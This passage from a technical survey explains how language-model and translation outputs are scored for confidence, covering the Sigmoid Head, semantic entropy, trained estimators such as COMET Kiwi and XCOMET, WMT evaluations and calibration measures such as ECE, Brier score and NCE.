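Dinh and Niehues later dealt with both causes of the problem by adding a second output layer, the Sigmoid Head, to a trained model. It converts the model's last internal state into a new set of logits and applies the sigmoid function to each one separately:

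σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores don't have to sum to 1, so several tokens can score close to 1. The original layer still generates the text, and the rest of the model stays unchanged.

The new layer learns from ordinary training text, with no human quality ratings. At each step, the reference token y* is the positive example, and a program draws ten other tokens as negative examples, N. The loss is

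L = −log p(y*) − Σ log(1 − p(v)), summed over the tokens v in N

This loss is low when the reference token scores close to 1 and the negative examples score close to 0. To avoid penalising valid alternatives, the program never draws dominant tokens as negative examples. It identifies them with the same rule as boosted probability. When the reference is "begin", for example, "start" is dominant, so the loss excludes it. Training raises the score of "start" in examples where it is the reference, so both words can end up with high scores.

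The choice of negative examples has a large effect. Random tokens are usually so obviously wrong that the layer learns little from them. Common words also appear far more often as positive examples than as random negatives, which raises their scores even where they are wrong. Dinh and Niehues therefore drew common tokens more often as negatives. On English–German translations by a small model, random negatives gave a correlation with quality of 0.163, below softmax's 0.199. Drawing negatives by token frequency raised it to 0.521, and also excluding dominant tokens raised it to 0.588. With the larger DeltaLM model, drawing by frequency alone gave only 0.209, but also excluding dominant tokens gave 0.508.

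The next table shows correlations for Tower. COMET Kiwi is a separate estimator trained on human ratings of translations.

| Test | Softmax | Boosted probability | Sigmoid Head | COMET Kiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own translations, English–German | 0.148 | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.562 |
| Own translations, English–Spanish | 0.183 | 0.446 | 0.415 | 0.525 |
| Own translations, English–Korean | 0.165 | 0.595 | 0.566 | 0.626 |
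| Other systems, four languages | 0.058 | 0.170 | 0.217 | 0.377 |
| Other systems, biomedical, seven languages | 0.098 | 0.314 | 0.325 | 0.197 |

The quality scores for Tower's own translations came from XCOMET, which had access to reference translations. COMET Kiwi comes from the same family of models, so its results there may be too favourable. People rated the translations in the last two rows, and both corrections improve on softmax there too, although the correlations on the general texts are low. On biomedical texts, both corrections beat COMET Kiwi, probably because COMET Kiwi was trained on ratings of other kinds of text.

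In the first test, the Sigmoid Head did better than boosted probability in seven of the nine languages Tower translated into, but in the biomedical test it did better in only four of seven. Boosted probability needs no training, so it is easier to try first. The Sigmoid Head adds one matrix multiplication per token and increases the parameter count by 1.9% for Tower, but by 31% for DeltaLM, which has a large vocabulary for its size.

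Length may account for part of the Sigmoid Head's advantage over softmax. Both methods multiply the token scores, and the product falls much more slowly with length when most scores are near 1.

Outside translation, the scores improved but often remained far from the right values. On TruthfulQA, a set of general questions, the cross-entropy loss of a small model's scores was 9.4 with softmax, 6.2 with boosted probability and 1.7 with the Sigmoid Head. A constant score of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69.

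### Grouping answers by meaning

Token-level corrections can't recognise that "Paris" and "It's Paris" give the same answer, because the two strings differ from the first word. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, compared complete answers instead. Their method samples several answers to a question, puts those with the same meaning into one group, and adds up the probabilities within each group. The entropy over the groups is the semantic entropy:

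p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over the answers s in group c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log₂ p(c | x), over the groups c

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The ordinary entropy is 1.36 bits. Grouping the first two answers by meaning gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a semantic entropy of 0.47 bits. If the second answer were "Rome", there would be three groups, and the semantic entropy would also be 1.36 bits. Adding up the probabilities of a word's copies in a word graph follows the same principle, but the copies are grouped by timing instead of meaning.

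A second model takes the question and two answers as input, and classifies the answers as matching if each implies the other. Both directions are necessary because "Paris, on the Seine" implies "Paris" but not the reverse. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of these classifications by hand and found that 92.7% were right on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a supplied passage.

Generating the extra answers takes most of the computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, which would require 90 judgements if the program checked every pair in both directions. In practice it needs fewer, because it compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. If all ten answers agree, it compares only nine pairs.

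*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for predicting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for a version of P(true) that showed the model its sampled answers. The models date from 2023 and have at most 70 billion parameters. P(true) seemed to improve with model size, and in newer tests by Seifi and colleagues, it did better on one-sentence answers than comparing ten samples did.

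A simpler version replaces token probabilities with each group's share of the samples, so groups of seven, two and one answers have an entropy of 1.16 bits. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performed about as well as the full one. The number of groups is also informative. On trivia questions, Kuhn and colleagues counted an average of 1.89 groups among ten samples when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The count alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

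Grouping can separate answers that a reader would treat as the same. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The program put these answers in different groups, so it wrongly reported high uncertainty.

Longer texts are harder still, because two biographies may agree on some facts and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. The amount of computation grows with the number of claims.

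Like other measures of uncertainty, semantic entropy can't be used to choose between answers to the same question. Choosing between them requires the probability of each answer's group, which is the basis of voting over sampled answers.

### When the dominant answer is wrong

Boosted probability, the Sigmoid Head and semantic entropy all rely on the model's probabilities to recognise good outputs. A mistake can therefore get a good score if the model assigns it a high probability relative to the alternatives, although the cases in which this happens differ between the methods.

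Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that sometimes gave the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, the right protein variant, and sometimes as KRAS G12D. Suppose the probability of the last letter is 0.50 for C and 0.45 for D. Boosted probability treats both letters as dominant and gives either one a score of 0.95, which hides the doubt visible in the raw probability. Semantic entropy puts the two answers in separate groups and equals 1 bit if the samples split evenly between them. Boosted probability is therefore risky for names, numbers and other facts, where the main alternatives usually have different meanings.

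If the model answered G12D every time, however, there would be only one group and the semantic entropy would be zero. Farquhar and colleagues claim that the method helps only with errors that change from sample to sample, not with consistent ones such as misconceptions learned from training data. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for this limit. It treats semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, the spread of outputs under one given model, and not of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing whether the model itself is right.

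Kuhn and colleagues' figures suggest that consistent errors are common. When the model answered a question about a supplied passage incorrectly, its ten samples formed only 1.77 groups on average, so all ten must have agreed in meaning on at least 23% of those questions. Some of these answers may have been right, since the automatic check counted an answer as wrong if its wording overlapped too little with the reference.

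The Sigmoid Head is not directly trained to reject the original model's most confident mistakes, because dominant tokens are never used as negative examples. Excluding these tokens from the negative examples still improved the results, which suggests that dominant tokens in the translation data were valid alternatives more often than errors.

With the weakest Whisper models, boosted probability predicted translation quality less well than raw probability did. Dinh and Niehues suggest that boosting amplified the models' overconfidence, and they recommend using a stronger model to score a weak model's output.

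## Training a separate quality estimator

A model's probabilities are a poor guide to mistakes it consistently makes with confidence, and some systems don't provide probabilities at all. In either case, it may be better to train a separate quality estimator on outputs that people or programs have labelled as good or bad. The estimator can use any information about the input and output, including the first model's probabilities. However, this approach requires labelled data, and the estimator may be unreliable on text unlike its training data.

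### Classifiers built on chosen features

Early estimators for translation combined many simple scores, called features, that each described a word or sentence. Blatz and colleagues used Chinese–English translations from a 2003 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency. They took their features from N-best lists, word graphs, translation tables and language models for both languages.

One of their classifiers, naive Bayes, multiplies the evidence from the features as if they were independent:

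P(correct | features) ∝ P(correct) × P(feature 1 | correct) × P(feature 2 | correct) × …

Suppose 80% of words are correct. A low word posterior is found for 10% of correct words and 50% of wrong ones, and a low IBM model 1 score for 20% of correct words and 60% of wrong ones. For a word with both low scores, multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.016 for "correct" and 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.060 for "wrong". The probability that the word is correct is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.060), or 0.21. If the two features usually occur together, multiplying their probabilities counts much of the same evidence twice, and 0.21 is too low. A neural network can learn smaller weights for features that overlap.

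For words, the posterior was the most useful feature from the translation system. Three versions of it combined with IBM model 1 did better than any other single feature.

The team had about 5,000 source sentences and between 101 and 16,384 candidate translations of each, or 500,000 to 80 million training examples. Nobody could grade that many by hand, so a program labelled them by comparing them with reference translations. *Training a Sentence-Level Machine Translation Confidence Measure* (Quirk, 2004) tested whether fewer but better labels would work. Six people graded each of 500 Spanish–English translations of technical text from 1 to 4, and an average of at least 3 counted as good. Quirk trained estimators on 350 of these sentences and tested them on the other 150. For comparison, a program labelled translations as good if their word error rate was in the lowest 5% or 30%. The table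 shows AUROC.

| Training data | Linear regression | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 sentences, lowest 5% | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 350 sentences, lowest 30% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 15,000 sentences, lowest 5% | 0.78 | – | 0.70 |
| 15,000 sentences, lowest 30% | 0.66 | – | 0.61 |
| 350 sentences, human grades | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Linear regression and the neural network did better when trained on 350 human-labelled sentences than on 15,000 automatically labelled ones. Quirk did not make this comparison for support vector machines because training them on the larger set was too slow. The test set had only 150 sentences, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the human labels gave better results in every comparison.

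Microsoft's translation system did not produce probabilities, so Quirk used other features, including sentence length, whether a parser could analyse the whole source sentence, and how well stretches of the training data covered it. Quirk also used the estimator to decide when to replace this system's translation with one from Systran. On 100 sentences, the average grade rose from 2.51 to 2.55, while always picking the better translation would have given 2.65.

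### Trained confidence modules for speech recognition

Labels are easier to obtain in speech recognition. A recording normally has one correct transcript, so a program can label every word by aligning the recogniser's output with that transcript. Weintraub and colleagues trained a neural network on features of words from telephone conversations, with a target of 1 for correct words and 0 for wrong ones. With enough data, the output of such a network approximates the probability that a word with those features is correct. Sanchis Navarro, Juan Císcar and Vidal (2012) proposed a smoothed naive Bayes classifier for the same task. Without smoothing, a feature value that never occurred with a wrong word in training would reduce the estimated probability of an error to zero.

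Some applications need confidence scores for alternative words as well as for those in the final transcript. In *Bi-directional Lattice Recurrent Neural Networks for Confidence Estimation*, Li, Ness and colleagues (2018) trained a network that scores every word in a word graph or confusion network. It processes the graph in both directions, so a word's score can depend on what comes before and after it, as in the forward-backward algorithm.

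End-to-end recognisers can also have a confidence module, like the word-level one that Qiu and colleagues trained. Caranica and colleagues describe one that uses a recogniser's internal features to predict a softmax temperature, leaving the recogniser unchanged. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, a predicted temperature of 2 lowers the top probability from 0.67 to 0.51. The tokens' ranking stays the same, so the module can lower the confidence in a doubtful word without changing the transcript.

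### Labels from corrections and ratings

In translation, comparing an output with an independent reference penalises good wordings that the reference translator didn't choose. Post-editing reduces this problem. A translator corrects the machine's output, and a program then compares the two versions. HTER, a measure of post-editing effort, is the number of edits between them divided by the number of words in the corrected version.

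The same comparison gives a label for each word. Words the translator kept are tagged OK, and words the translator replaced or deleted are tagged BAD. Suppose the output is "she gave book to him" and the corrected version is "she gave the book to her". Only "him" is tagged BAD, and HTER is 2/6, or 0.33. Some data sets also tag the gaps between words to cover omissions, which ordinary word scores can't do. In this example, the gap before "book" would be BAD because "the" is missing.

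WMT's shared tasks have used several kinds of labels. WMT (2014) had participants predict how much effort correcting a translation seemed to need, on a scale from 1 to 3. For the 2016 edition, professional translators corrected German translations of English computing texts, including 12,000 sentences for training. *USFD's Phrase-level Quality Estimation Systems* (Logacheva, Blain and Specia, 2016) describes two entries that labelled short phrases. Their features included the longest word sequence that joined a phrase to its neighbours and also occurred in a language model. About a quarter of the labels were BAD, and the system worked best when trained only on the 9,280 sentences that contained errors.

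Post-edits record what a translator changed, but many of the changes don't correct errors. *Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Chinese translation of "It is happy for me to be asked to speak here". The post-editor moved "I am very happy" to the end and replaced the words for "asked" and "speak" with synonyms. The tagging program marked all of these words as BAD, although the translation was good.

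To measure how often this happens, Yang and colleagues hired translators to mark errors directly in translations that already had post-edit tags. The translators never saw the post-edits, and they ignored synonyms and punctuation as long as the meaning was right.

| | German, post-edits | German, direct marking | Chinese, post-edits | Chinese, direct marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words tagged BAD (training data) | 28.2% | 9.6% | 54.3% | 16.6% |
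| Sentences with no BAD words (of 1,000) | 78 | 468 | 5 | 499 |

Part of the difference comes from the instructions. A company that wants to predict translators' workload should probably use post-edit tags, since translators spend time on optional changes too. Those tags would cause far too many false alarms if they were used to warn readers about mistranslations. A weakness of direct marking is that the translators rarely marked omissions. The share of gaps tagged BAD fell from 4.6% with post-edit tags to 0.5% with direct marking in German, and from 8.0% to 0.3% in Chinese.

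Recent WMT tasks mostly use direct human judgements. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark each error as minor or major and then rate the translation from 0 to 100, where 33 means "flawed" and 66 means "good". In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators also choose a category for each error, and a formula computes the score instead, usually by subtracting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

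### How COMET Kiwi and XCOMET work

Most estimators now start from a pretrained encoder, a network that converts text into a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. Developers no longer have to design features, because training adapts the encoder's vectors to the task. The word tagger that Yang and colleagues built is a simple example. A program joins the source sentence and its translation into a single input for XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. The vector h_j for each translated token then depends on every token in both texts. A final layer turns it into the probability that the token is good:

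s_j = σ(w · h_j)

The training loss is −log s_j if the correct tag is OK and −log(1 − s_j) if it is BAD. Unlike the probability that a translation model assigns to a word while generating it, s_j also depends on the words that come later in the translation.

COMET Kiwi has a similar design but predicts a score for the whole translation, using the source and the translation without a reference. The 2022 version started from an encoder called InfoXLM. Its developers trained it to predict human ratings from WMT's 2017 to 2019 tasks and from MLQE-PE, the collection that Yang and colleagues re-annotated.

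XCOMET starts from a larger encoder and uses human ratings and marked errors to jointly learn to predict a score for the whole translation and an error label for each token. Neighbouring tokens with error labels form an error span. XCOMET can also take a reference translation as input. Its error probabilities found wrong words better than any untrained score that Sarti and colleagues tested.

Since human labels are scarce, developers often pretrain an estimator on artificial labels. They machine-translate text that already has a human translation, treat the human translation as a corrected version of the machine's output, and tag the differences automatically. Yang and colleagues tested estimators trained this way against errors that annotators had marked directly. The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient.

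| Training | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial tags only | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 7,000 human-labelled sentences only | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Artificial tags, then human labels | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Corrected artificial tags, then human labels | 0.28 | 0.41 |

Tens of millions of artificial examples were less useful than 7,000 human-labelled sentences, much as Quirk had found with simpler methods. The artificial tags clearly helped only after correction. In one version of this correction, a program replaces phrases in the translation with the matching phrases from the human version and uses a language model to measure whether the text becomes more fluent. It then tags the phrases whose replacement improves fluency most relative to their length.

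### Trained estimators and prompted models at WMT

A general language model can also rate translations when prompted for a score. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared such models with trained estimators on 16 language pairs. At the system level, they measured how well each method agreed with people about which of two translation systems was better, allowing for statistical uncertainty. At the segment level, they measured how often each method agreed with people about which of two translations of the same text was better, or whether they were tied. The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs that had references.

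| Method | Basis | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of meaning to a reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap with a reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Prompted GPT-4.1 mini | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Gemma 3, trained on human ratings | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| TASER-No-Ref | Prompted o3 | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Sentinel-cand | Trained, with the translation as its only input | 0.572 | 0.494 |
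| GPT-4.1 | Standard prompt | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| COMET Kiwi (2022) | Trained on human ratings | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| UvA-MT | Average token likelihood from Gemma 3 | 0.466 | 0.464 |
| Claude 4 | Standard prompt | 0.833 | 0.352 |

Prompted models were clearly better than trained estimators at comparing systems. For single segments, the results depended more on how developers used the model. GEMBA-v2 did better than GPT-4.1, a larger model, did with the organisers' standard prompt. It also did slightly better than the best of the trained estimators that don't use references. Newer language models may do even better.

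GPT-4.1 and COMET Kiwi were almost equally accurate on segments but differed widely in accuracy on systems. Random errors in segment scores largely cancel out when averaged over a whole test set, so COMET Kiwi's errors were probably systematic, favouring some translation systems over others. COMET Kiwi also did slightly worse than Sentinel-cand, which can't detect mistranslations because it never receives the source text. The organisers include Sentinel-cand to find out how well a method can do without the source.

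UvA-MT adjusted a language model so that its likelihoods better matched translation quality, then used the average likelihood as the score. This entry ranked near the bottom, but a single result is limited evidence about likelihood scores in general.

The organisers made the test unusually hard by choosing difficult source texts and long, paragraph-like segments. At the segment level, simple comparisons with a reference outperformed trained metrics that had recently done well, a result Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain. Automatic systems also still had difficulty identifying the exact position and severity of errors, with large gaps between them and people.

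### New kinds of text and the cost of labels

Trained estimators can lose accuracy on subjects missing from their training data, as COMET Kiwi did on the biomedical texts used to test the Sigmoid Head. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with XCOMET. Professional translators corrected translations of biomedical abstracts, and other professionals rated the corrected versions clearly better than the originals. XCOMET's scores did not improve, whatever the quality of the original translation.

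Labelling text from the new field is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of work. Yang and colleagues had two translators mark each sentence. If the two disagreed, they passed the sentence to another pair, and repeated this until a pair agreed. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the human evaluation for WMT 2026 contains 102,060 annotated items with 561,481 marked errors.

Annotators may be hard to find for languages with few speakers. To develop an estimator for Northern Sámi, *Pterodactyl* (2026) used 2,000 text segments and damaged half of them by leaving out words, inserting random ones or changing the punctuation. This takes almost no resources, but random damage is probably easier to detect than a fluent mistranslation.

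### Error highlights for professional translators

*QE4PE* also tested whether highlighting probable errors helps the people who correct them. The study involved 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch, on social media posts and biomedical abstracts. Six of them corrected the translations in advance, and 12 rated the results. The other 24 did the main editing, with three per language in each of four conditions:

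- No highlights.
- Unsupervised highlights, from the variance of the translation model's log probabilities over ten dropout passes.
- Supervised highlights, from XCOMET's default labels.
- Oracle highlights, on text that at least two of the three advance translators had changed.

No type of highlight made translators consistently faster. Differences between translators mattered much more. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time when it included which translator and which segment were involved, but only 41% without them.

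The effect of highlights on speed also depended on the kind of text. Sarti and colleagues compared each translator's speed with highlights to the same person's speed on later documents without them. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of the translators were slower with highlights, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster, by up to three times, possibly because a clumsy phrase in a post is quick to fix, while translators stop to check the terminology when a medical term is highlighted. These figures are rough because the later documents were different and fewer.

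Highlights changed how much translators edited. The table shows the share of text that translators changed in each condition. For translators who saw no highlights, it also shows how much of the text they changed would have been highlighted. This measures the highlights' accuracy without their influence on editing.

| Highlights | Changed, Italian | Changed, Dutch | Edits covered, Italian | Edits covered, Dutch |
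|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% | – | – |
| Random | – | – | 18% | 19% |
| Unsupervised | 13% | 11% | 37% | 31% |
| Supervised | 16% | 9% | 35% | 24% |
| Oracle | 12% | 10% | 55% | 40% |

Highlights more than doubled the amount of editing in Italian but reduced it in Dutch. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences contributed, but each condition had only three translators, so individual habits could also have a large effect. Supervised highlights from XCOMET, which was trained on human error annotations, were no better than unsupervised ones at predicting what translators changed.

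Editing improved the translations in every condition, and average ratings differed little between conditions. The conditions differed more in how many serious errors translators corrected. The researchers had planted 13 such errors, for example by removing a negation or changing a medical term, and translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them than translators without. The unsupervised highlights covered all 13 in both languages.

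Most translators still said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several found the highlights distracting, and only one of the six with oracle highlights said the highlights made editing faster and easier. So better error detection alone may not make highlights more useful to professionals.

How a program displays highlights may also matter. In Slator's *Does Word-Level Quality Estimation Really Improve AI Translation Post-Editing*, Ricardo Rei of Unbabel, the company that developed COMET, reported that highlights had improved Unbabel's translations, but the company had no data on editing time. Marketing texts caused false alarms because good translations of them are often not literal. For difficult content like this, Unbabel shows only highlights its estimator is highly confident in.

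### Letting good translations skip review

An estimator can also save work by identifying translations that need no correction. Adam Bittlingmayer, who runs the translation company ModelFront, told Slator that ModelFront's customers already skip human editing for verified segments. He argued that translators should work on the rest without highlights.

WMT (2026) introduced a task for this use, in which participants label each segment as error-free or not. *Pterodactyl* used a similar definition of error-free for its development data, requiring a human rating of at least 85 out of 100 and no marked errors. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an entry that prompts GPT-4.1 mini in three passes to find errors, merges the results, and labels a segment error-free if no errors remain.

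WMT ranks the entries by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which doesn't account for how serious each kind of mistake is. A company would usually want a stricter threshold than the one that scores best in the task, because publishing a bad translation may do real harm, while sending a good one to an editor only wastes a few minutes.

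## Checking and repairing calibration

If a company publishes translations without review when they score about 0.95, and only 80% of them are good, readers get four times as many bad ones as the score implies. AUROC can't reveal this gap. Checking calibration requires a sample of outputs, each with its score and a label marking it right or wrong.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

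A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence for each bin of outputs, where the bins are ranges of confidence, often ten of equal width. The points for a perfectly calibrated score lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that the diagram doesn't show how many outputs are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few outputs.

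Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin b by its share of the N outputs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, over the bins b

Suppose a system produces ten outputs. Five score 0.9, five score 0.6, and three in each group are right. Both groups therefore have an accuracy of 0.6, so the gaps between score and accuracy are 0.3 and 0. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the outputs gives a calibration error of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. Scoring all ten outputs 0.6 would reduce the error to 0, but the scores still wouldn't help separate right outputs from wrong ones.

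The result also depends on the bins. If four outputs in each group are right instead of three, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, and the error is again 0.15. A single bin for all ten outputs would have an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.8. Its error would be 0.05, because overconfidence in one group offsets part of the underconfidence in the other.

Bins with few outputs cause the opposite problem. The accuracy of five outputs can only be a multiple of 0.2, so five outputs scored 0.9 always show a gap of at least 0.1, even if the score is perfectly calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) avoided nearly empty bins by putting the same number of predictions in each. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of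 bins.

An average can also hide a large error in a small bin. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.3 in the first example. In Jia and Van hamme's test on clean audiobooks, the expected error for tokens was under two percentage points, but the maximum was 20. A separate confidence network cut the expected error to 0.43 points, but the maximum was 21. Most tokens in such tests are right and have high scores, so they dominate the average. The maximum matters more to someone who acts on the doubtful tokens, though it may come from a bin with very little data.

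### Brier score and normalised cross entropy

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence q and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (q − y)²

It needs no bins, and a constant score can't bring it to zero unless every output has the same outcome. If an output has probability p of being right, the expected Brier score for a stated confidence of q is

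p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right measures miscalibration and is zero when q = p. The second is smallest when p is close to 0 or 1, so the Brier score also rewards discrimination. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a measure whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

Speech researchers often use another measure based on a proper scoring rule, normalised cross entropy (NCE):

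NCE = (H_base − H_score) / H_base

H_score is the average surprisal of the outcomes, where the surprisal is −log₂ q for a right output and −log₂(1 − q) for a wrong one. H_base is the same average when every output's confidence is set to the overall accuracy. Perfect scores have an NCE of 1, and scores no better than this constant have an NCE of 0 or less. The table shows all the measures for the ten outputs, six of which are right, and adds a third set of scores.

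| Scores | ECE | Brier | NCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five and 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.285 | −0.23 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 for the six right, 0.3 for the four wrong | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 1 |

The third set has the highest calibration error, but it is the only one that can separate right outputs from wrong ones. It scores best on both the Brier score and NCE.

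Wessel and colleagues objected to NCE because a single wrong word with a confidence of 1 makes the cross entropy infinite. A wrong word adds 3.3 bits to the cross entropy at a confidence of 0.9 and 10 bits at 0.999, while its squared error rises only from 0.81 to almost 1. Huo and colleagues also note that NCE penalises overconfident outliers more severely than ECE does. The heavy penalty is useful if confident mistakes are especially harmful, but it also means that a few words can determine which of two systems scores better.

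At low error rates, however, NCE can favour overconfident methods, according to *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation* (2022). This is probably because a method that scores almost every word close to 1 is seldom penalised when almost every word is right. *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (2020) points out that two methods can have the same area under the curve but different NCE. Reporting AUROC with either the Brier score or NCE is therefore more informative than reporting any one of them alone.

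### How models become miscalibrated

Once a network gets most of its training examples right, further training can keep raising its confidence, including its confidence in the mistakes it makes on new data. Guo and colleagues observed this in an image classifier with 110 layers. Late in training, its loss on test images rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so anyone who cared mainly about accuracy would have kept training. In their experiments, calibration was also worse in larger networks and in those trained with less regularisation (a limit on how closely a network fits its training data), although they do not claim to have shown the cause.

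*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reports a similar problem in question-answering models such as T5, which were accurate but poorly calibrated. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues found much better calibration in base models of up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models assigned to the letters were well calibrated on many sets of questions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

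Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. These models seemed miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) also reported that RLHF harmed calibration. Few developers have published such results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

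### Why base models might be calibrated over meanings

Pretraining directly penalises a model when its next-token probabilities don't match how often each token follows, so it is not surprising that its probabilities for single-letter answers are calibrated. Calibration on longer answers is harder to explain, because the same answer can be worded in many ways and the training loss doesn't depend on meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation that is partly proved and partly conjectured.

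One way to measure a model's confidence is to sample 50 answers to a question and group them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. The confidence is the largest group's share of the samples, and the model counts as correct if that group's answer is right. A model is calibrated over meanings if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, the largest group's answer should be right on 70% of the questions where that group has 70% of the samples.

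Suppose a model fails this test and is right on only 60% of those questions. It could lower its loss without learning anything new about them. Whenever its confidence is 0.7, it could multiply the probability of every wording of its top answer by 6/7 and the probability of every other text by 4/3. The top answer would then have a probability of 0.6, and the expected loss would fall by about 0.03 bits per question. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind, based only on its confidence in the top answer, can lower its loss on those questions.

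Pretraining minimises the same loss, so it should already have made any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is a conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a theorem by Błasiok and colleagues that supports a weaker version, but they have no proof for real language models. If the conjecture is right, it would also explain why base language models are better calibrated than many image classifiers, because developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on new data starts to rise.

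The argument also needs an account of when the adjustment is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting before the answer appears. Suppose a model starts with "Paris" with probability 0.4 and "It's" with probability 0.6, and "It's" leads to the answer Paris half the time. The total probability of the answer Paris is 0.7. Lowering it to 0.6 requires reducing the probability of starting with "Paris" to 0.34, raising that of "It's" to 0.66, and reducing the probability of Paris after "It's" from 0.5 to 0.39.

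To compute these changes, the model must estimate at every step how likely the text so far is to end in its top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities from these estimates and the original probabilities. A network could therefore represent the adjustment, but the claim that training would find it also remains a conjecture.

Together, the steps suggest that a base model will be calibrated over meanings if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't predict which answer is right. The argument applies only to questions similar to the training data, and Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

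### Testing the effects of post-training and reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Their prompts asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for maths, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps before answering. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they gave short answers or full sentences, including models with less than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size, but that was for lettered options, so the results may not conflict.

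Training with rewards or preferences does not minimise the pretraining loss, so the argument for calibration does not apply to it. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The clearest comparison was between three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model was fairly well calibrated, as was a version fine-tuned on example responses with the same type of loss as pretraining. A version further trained on preferences between answers was significantly less well calibrated.

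Chain-of-thought reasoning should also break the mechanism, since a model usually can't predict the result of a hard calculation before working through it. Base models that were calibrated when they answered maths problems without reasoning became underconfident when they reasoned first. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave other answers. For example, if 30 of 50 samples agree, the confidence is 0.6, although the majority answer may be right nearly every time. The 0.6 is still a good estimate of the chance that a single sampled answer is right. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on school maths problems and overconfident on a harder set.

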